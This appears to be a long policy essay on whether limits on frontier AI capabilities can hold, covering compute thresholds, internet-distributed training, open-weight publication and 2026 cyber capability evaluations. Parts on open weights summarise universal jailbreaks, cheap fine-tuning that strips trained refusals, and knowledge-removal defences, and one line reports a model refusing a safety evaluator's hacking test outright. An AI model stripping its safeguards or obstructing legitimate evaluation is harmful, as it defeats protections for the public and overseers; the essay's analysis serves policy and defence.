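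The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows, because developers keep spending more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

A regulator has reasons both to raise a compute threshold and to lower it. Raising it keeps the number of regulated models manageable and attention on the frontier. Lowering it is necessary to keep covering a dangerous capability that later appears in models trained with less compute, where it is just as dangerous. Lowering matters more for a fixed limit on capabilities, because the concern there is who can reach a known level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them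 with other measures.

Training frontier models took less compute than many people had assumed. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stated that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Many of these models needed considerably less, and some of the models under 10^26 pushed the frontier forward.

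According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

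But even the lower threshold would miss some relevant open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, Z.AI's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each trained with between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations.

Kaplan's statement also worries people who hope for an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to Plan A, a proposed agreement that would make algorithmic progress public. The plan relies on inspectors monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use that progress. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter.

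Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, is less alarmed, because "most" Claude models need not include the strongest, Mythos and Fable. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods cut this by a factor of three, so a model of the same level would still need about 10^26. But Moonshot passed Fable 5 on one index within five months. If Nesov's guess is right, Moonshot either used far more compute than it had for Kimi K2.5 or made up much of the difference in other ways, such as distillation.

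### What a training run costs and what research costs

The rough cost estimates below indicate who could afford such a run. They assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, rents for $2 an hour and trains at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Training compute | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | 1,700 | $8 million |
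| 10^25 | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million |

Many companies and nearly all governments could pay $140 million for a run with 10^26 operations, but finding out how to use the chips well costs much more. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. One such run would take less than half a per cent of the yearly figure. The rest covers serving customers, other models and the experiments that show which methods work.

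To reproduce a capability that the leaders have already shown, outsiders need enough compute for the final run and some experiments, but they can skip many ideas that failed elsewhere. To go beyond the limit, they have to do the research themselves, without knowing in advance how much compute the next step requires.

Whether outsiders could reach general AI systems, which do most intellectual work at least as well as people, depends on the second task. Suppose the leaders stop two years short of such a system. In the follower model, outsiders with an independent share of 0.5 need about four and a half years to get there, and those with a share of 0.25 need more than eight and a half. In the compute calculation, if a general system would take 10^28 operations with today's methods (an invented figure), a developer limited to 10^25 would need almost four years at a sixfold yearly gain and seven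 and a half at a yearly gain of 2.5 times. On either calculation, a stop by the leaders delays general AI by years unless something speeds up the outsiders' research.

In principle, outsiders have chips available to them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But the rest is spread across many owners and uses, and a frontier project needs a large share of it in one place. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export rules and smuggling also affect what chips Chinese developers can obtain.

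### Training over the internet

Outsiders without a large data centre could combine smaller groups of chips over the internet. Such a project might have no single owner for a government to regulate.

The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, each machine works on different text and shares its proposed changes to the weights with all the others, often every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Newer methods, such as DiLoCo from Google DeepMind, therefore let each group of chips train alone for many steps before sharing a compressed summary.

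Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines across three continents, each with eight H100 chips, and finished in November 2024. The machines exchanged results only every 100 training steps and in compressed form, which cut the traffic between them about 400-fold. In May 2025 Nous Research, another American developer, began a larger run called Consilience. Covenant AI followed in March 2026 with Covenant-72B, which independent participants trained together without a central operator vetting them.

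The table estimates the compute with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter and token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience, as planned | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Covenant-72B used about a twelfth as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and about a two-hundredth of 10^26 operations. It performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, so projects of this kind trail ordinary open-weight developers by years.

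Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models, but that their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five years. They would catch up much sooner if the frontier stopped growing. Growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would reach 10^26 operations in less than two years.

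That extrapolation is a poor forecast because the early runs were tiny, and growing from a hundred chips to a few thousand is much easier than finding 29,000. Owners of that many data-centre chips usually have paying customers for them. Home computers cannot easily replace them, because their chips lack the memory for large models. Prime Intellect used an ordinary cluster of 512 chips for its later INTELLECT-3. For the next few years, a company with one large data centre is more likely to undermine a restriction on capabilities than thousands of volunteers are.

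Projects that train models over the internet are better suited to reinforcement learning. Scattered machines can each attempt problems separately and send back only their answers, as they did for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Participants can also start from an open-weight model that someone else has paid to pretrain. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that the leaders' existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. If this also becomes true of open-weight models, outsiders could skip pretraining, the most expensive stage.

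### Whether outsiders could automate AI research

The estimates of several years for general AI assume that outsiders do research at a steady speed. They would be far too long if outsiders could hand the research to AI. Anthropic already hands some of its own research to AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

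*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that governments can stop frontier AI development without banning open weights. danielms, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, regards recursive self-improvement as the greatest danger from AI and wants governments to stop frontier development. The paper argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to improve themselves, and that developers outside the frontier lack the enormous amounts of compute that training and research require. It adds that the leading developers' internal models are far ahead in AI research, probably by a growing margin.

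Compute limits what AI assistance can achieve. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading developer 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments need chips as well as staff, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

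Automating research could make a shortage of compute more damaging. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. An outsider with as many good researchers as a leader but a tenth of the compute then produces 32 per cent as much research. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips, so the outsider can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and its output falls to 10 per cent of the leader's.

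This supports danielms as long as the leaders keep going. Under a fixed limit, though, the outsiders' absolute speed matters, not their speed relative to the leaders. If full automation makes research ten times as fast for a company with the leaders' compute, an outsider with a tenth of that compute would work as fast as the leaders did before automation. In the follower model, its independent share rises to 1. The outsider passes the limit after four months, then continues at the frontier's old speed and gets faster as its models improve.

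Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed for each experiment, each AI researcher and the final training run, so today's frontier-scale resources will be within reach of more developers in two or three years. McCandlish expects capabilities to keep accelerating as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not become much larger. But developers still have to test ideas at scale, however much skilled AI labour they have.

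danielms is therefore probably right about the present and less safe as a guide to a limit that lasts for years. Much depends on where the leaders stop. If they stop well below the level at which AI can do research on its own, outsiders have to cover the remaining distance with human researchers and scarce chips, which could take many years. If they stop just above it, outsiders who catch up within a year acquire the very tool they need to go further.

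## Why a single publication of weights is enough

Developers who haven't adopted a restriction can still keep their models closed when they reach the restricted capability. But if even one of them publishes the weights of a model that has it, the capability stays available, whatever the other developers decide afterwards.

### What a developer gives up

Closed models have flaws in their safeguards too. In tests of Grok 4.5, made by xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Google, the safety nonprofit Far.ai discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. xAI and Google can fix these flaws, look for people who exploit them, and ban their accounts. A developer that has published its weights can only publish a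 repaired version and hope that people switch to it.

Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July 2026 on NVIDIA's website, points out that such software now supports most of the internet. But the comparison doesn't hold for repairs. The person running a faulty program has a reason to install the repair because they are usually the one at risk, while someone running a model to harm others has no such reason and can keep the old version.

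Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. They may well be more secure for a company that wants to keep its data away from a supplier. But that security protects whoever runs the model. It does not replace the controls that protected everyone else, which the developer lost by publishing the weights.

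Licences are a weak substitute for those controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Copies are also hard to trace because people modify models, rename them and build them into other products. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

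A developer that cannot correct a mistake later has to rely on tests before release. These can reveal that a model is dangerous, but machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that they "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model anyway, but as a closed service whose safeguards it could tighten if new evidence appeared.

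### Removing trained refusals

The main safeguard that remains in published weights is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove its knowledge, and further training can reverse the change. Most attempts to make refusals tamper-resistant have failed after a few dozen steps of further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can even weaken refusals by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose.

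OpenAI ran worst-case tests before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. These tests measure what a model can do after someone has trained it for harmful purposes. One test covered the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

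But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on the same test. Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already obtain, and by that standard gpt-oss added little. The standard is reasonable for a single decision but less reassuring over a series of them, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Small increases in risk from ten developers can add up to a large one.

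Some open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone modifies them. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on such tasks. Z.AI can screen requests to its own service, but not to copies that others run.

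### Safeguards that survive publication

Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025, researchers filtered text about dual-use biology out of a training set and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models showed no visible loss of other abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Filtering doesn't remove a model's ability to understand such information, and that ability grows as models improve.

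Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants one version with virology and one without has to train two models. AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic have tested a cheaper way, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject.
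2. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way.
3. When it trains on virology text, it uses its general knowledge to make predictions, but mostly or only the virology neurons learn from the result.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology neurons, and most of the knowledge goes with them.

With four subjects, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. An open-weight developer could publish the version that lacks all four and give the others only to vetted laboratories.

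*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested removing knowledge by deleting modules from a model with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as leaving the subject out of training, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. Retraining restored nearly all the knowledge in a model whose developer had tried to remove it after training.

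The method also worked at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model without the module by how far through training an unmodified model had reached the same accuracy on virology text. A score of 0.5 means the model did as well as the unmodified one did halfway through training. Scores fell as the models grew, so larger models lost relatively more, but they were still better at virology in absolute terms than the smaller ones. If a certain absolute level is dangerous, a large enough model might reach it even without the module.

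Real training data is rarely labelled by subject, and a developer cannot check trillions of tokens by hand. With half of the labels removed, GRAM isolated the knowledge better than filtering did, because the virology neurons still learned most from unlabelled virology text.

The largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out real tasks, and they haven't yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company hasn't used the method in any production model and may never use it. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is a likely example, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as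 writing good software, which most customers want models to do.

Even a perfect restriction would protect only the models of developers who chose to use it before training started. If one developer trains on everything and publishes the weights, the others' precautions become much less effective.

### Who can run a published model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes. The table shows how much memory several models need, based on rounded sizes, and how many 80-gigabyte H100 chips are needed to hold the weights alone. The sizes of Qwen 3.8 and Inkling come from the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

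| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 1, or a good home graphics card |

H100 chips usually come in machines of eight, so running Kimi K3 takes three machines. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A company or a well-funded criminal group can afford this, and renting them for just an afternoon costs a few hundred dollars.

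A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run them on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already owns stronger models. This is reasonable for attacks that need thousands of copies running at once, but it applies less to someone who needs a few correct answers about a pathogen.

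The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If large open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, home users get the same capability up to about eight months later, from a newer, smaller model that may have been trained on the large one's outputs.

That finding predates the multi-trillion-parameter models of 2026. Small models also catch up more in some areas than in others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the smallest kept most of R1's score on one mathematics test but less than half on a test of graduate-level science. Capabilities that depend on knowing many facts, as much of biology does, may therefore take longer to reach home computers than those that depend on reasoning.

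### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action that affects everyone. Each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and some will be too optimistic. Since it takes only one party to act, the most optimistic one decides for all, even if nobody is reckless or selfish.

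Pre-release tests leave so much room for judgement that developers can disagree about whether a model's weights are safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If publishing a certain capability would be harmful, but each of ten developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging it harmless and publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

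Sharing information would make a mistake much less likely. If each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error, a 10 per cent chance of a mistake means that a mistake occurs when the error exceeds 1.28 standard deviations. If the ten developers averaged their estimates and all acted on the result, the standard deviation of the error would be 1/√10 as large. The same mistake would then require an error of more than 4.05 standard deviations, which happens about once in 40,000 cases.

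Real developers' errors are correlated, however, because they use similar tests and read the same research. Correlation makes it less likely that at least one publishes, because developers tend to publish in the same circumstances. In each row of the table, every developer has an overall 10 per cent chance of publishing.

| How ten developers decide | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
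| Independently | 65% |
| Each has an 18% chance in half of all cases and 2% in the rest | 52% |
| Each has a 40% chance in a quarter of all cases and none in the rest | 25% |
| All always decide alike | 10% |

But correlated errors also make averaging less useful. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, pooling their estimates does not correct it.

One developer's decision to publish weights can also lead others to do the same. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.AI, says that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. Judging releases by marginal risk, the risk each adds to what is already available, has a similar effect because a second release looks harmless after the first.

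The averages in the table also do not show how much developers differ. If nine have a 10 per cent chance of publishing and the tenth has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that at least one publishes is 96 per cent. Several developers now publish nearly every model they make, partly because they judge it safe and partly because it serves their interests, so better shared estimates of the danger would not be enough to stop them.

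### Why developers publish

Releasing weights for free gives a newcomer a way into the market. Li says that customers in the United States would not accept a service run by a Chinese company, so Z.AI has to release its weights to reach them. It can then earn money from its own hosted service and from partnerships (quoted in Cheung and Wang). In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Most business tasks do not need the smartest model, and alternatives can cost up to 50 times less.

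Restrictions on closed models strengthen this appeal. In 2026 the US government briefly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, its first on an AI model. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it and run it across borders. A closed service is less attractive to foreign customers if governments or its developer can switch it off, so voluntary limits on access could also make open models more appealing.

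China's government has its own reasons to encourage publication. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights partly make up for this, because developers around the world improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to published models, and ministries, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on secret data. Abroad, free models help China set technical standards. Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecoms companies used to enter developing countries before selling them the rest of the network.

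The House Homeland Security Committee describes the strategy as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent. The committee's Republican chairman wants to restrict these models, but the quotations in its report come from Chinese sources. For example, researchers at a state academy described the approach as cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

American companies publish weights partly in response to competitors such as DeepSeek. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence, and it performed about as well on reasoning as the company's o4-mini. Two months later the start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion as a Western answer to DeepSeek (State of AI). Nvidia publishes models because it sells the chips people need to customise them. Like the open-source movement since the 1980s, some developers and many researchers also believe that a technology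 this important should not belong to a few companies. They might keep publishing even if it stopped being profitable.

### Why some developers stop

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can sell the model without sharing the cost of training it. As training and research become more expensive, publishing the weights becomes harder to justify to investors.

Alibaba has moved partly in this direction. It has published most Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports from January 2026 that the technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about revenue. They add that the dispute may have contributed to a senior executive's departure. ByteDance, which has a large business of its own to support, keeps its main models closed.

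Meta's position has shifted too. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI and said that publishing models did not hurt Meta, because it does not make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. So even a company that can afford to give its models away may stop as they become more powerful.

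Developers have found compromises between full publication and closure. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before it uploaded the weights, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. These licence terms may bring in money from established companies, but they don't stop a criminal who ignores them.

### China's policy

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so its government could change the odds of publication more than any company could. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and stronger security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government insists on both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits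 on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

Chinese legal scholars have proposed a tiered system. Under one version, basic models would only have to be registered, frontier models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would generally stay closed. Another scholar wants to ban the publication of any weights that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons, but none of these proposals has been adopted.

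On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but it exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The outright prohibitions are narrower. They include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

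Observers disagree about how far this will go. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, had already predicted that the country's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing that it can stop open releases but is not yet doing so. The next big release supports Thorbecke's view. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft.

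If China did stop publication, the best new open-weight models would come from elsewhere. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese ban would roughly double the lag at first. The lag could grow further, because some American developers, such as Thinking Machines, have used Chinese open-weight models to help train their own. They could keep using the versions already published but would get no new ones.

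## What a lead of a few months is worth: cyberattack capabilities in 2026

If some developer will eventually publish a dangerous capability, the value of the leaders' restraint depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first developer to reach a capability spends a lot of money on it, and the cost then falls, so everyone else gets some warning before it becomes cheap. Toner argued that governments should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences, because they cannot keep the capability scarce for long. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, had made a similar case. It distinguishes defences that discourage a harmful use, block it or repair the damage. In cybersecurity, these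 could be criminal penalties, software patches and backups.

Cyberattack capability is the best-documented test of this idea. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking ability to defenders instead of releasing it to the public. By November an open-weight model had probably matched it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A hacker has to find a vulnerability, or flaw, in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control or steal data. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, could do both. Anthropic had not trained it for security work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working alone, which are skills that other developers also want their models to have.

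Mythos Preview was a clearer advance in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. No good test measured how well models find flaws, and earlier models were already skilled at it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised several false alarms.

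Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model so they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had similar models. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October Anthropic widened access again, to vetted security teams (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

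Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a similar model for a small set of companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 for Mythos Preview (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Epoch AI still considers Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits. It says some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

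### What defenders did with the time

Companies that control their own code moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities published across 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level. Some of this increase probably came from extra spending on searching, not from the model's skill.

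Open-source software, which many companies build into their products, was harder to repair because volunteers often maintain it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the pace was limited by how quickly people could confirm and report each flaw, then design and distribute a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies repairing their own code used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

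Later counts of fixed vulnerabilities are still low, though they disagree. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records in November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). The total of 37,966 includes duplicates and many findings that nobody has checked yet.

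Many findings are also less serious than they first appear. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. A low repair rate therefore somewhat overstates the remaining danger. But Anthropic's count implies only about 80 confirmed patches a month since April. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 vulnerabilities would take more than four and a half years to patch. The true rate is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

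### How far behind open-weight models were

In July AISI published its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or figuring out how unfamiliar software works. The tasks ranged from ones that required some technical background to ones that required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

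AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it came out.

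From these results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the network results because it had fewer networks than tasks, and because a model could get stuck on a network if it lacked either hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table pairs each one with a closed model that did about as well on the narrow tasks, and uses the developers' advertised prices. Task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

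| Open-weight and closed model | Cost per task | Cost per network run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times on the network for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. Since one success can be enough, the extra runs could help, but only if the model sometimes succeeds.

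AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The next strong open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had not made that jump when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

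Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

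### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Z.AI came closer with GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. When Z.AI announced the model on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. An outside developer was copying Anthropic's approach, though for a much shorter time. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). But Epoch AI considers that test essentially too easy for the best models, so the high score does not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

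In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it roughly matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, probably matched Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June and did modestly better in Anthropic's tests. On one cyber test, it completed 36.7 per cent of the attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

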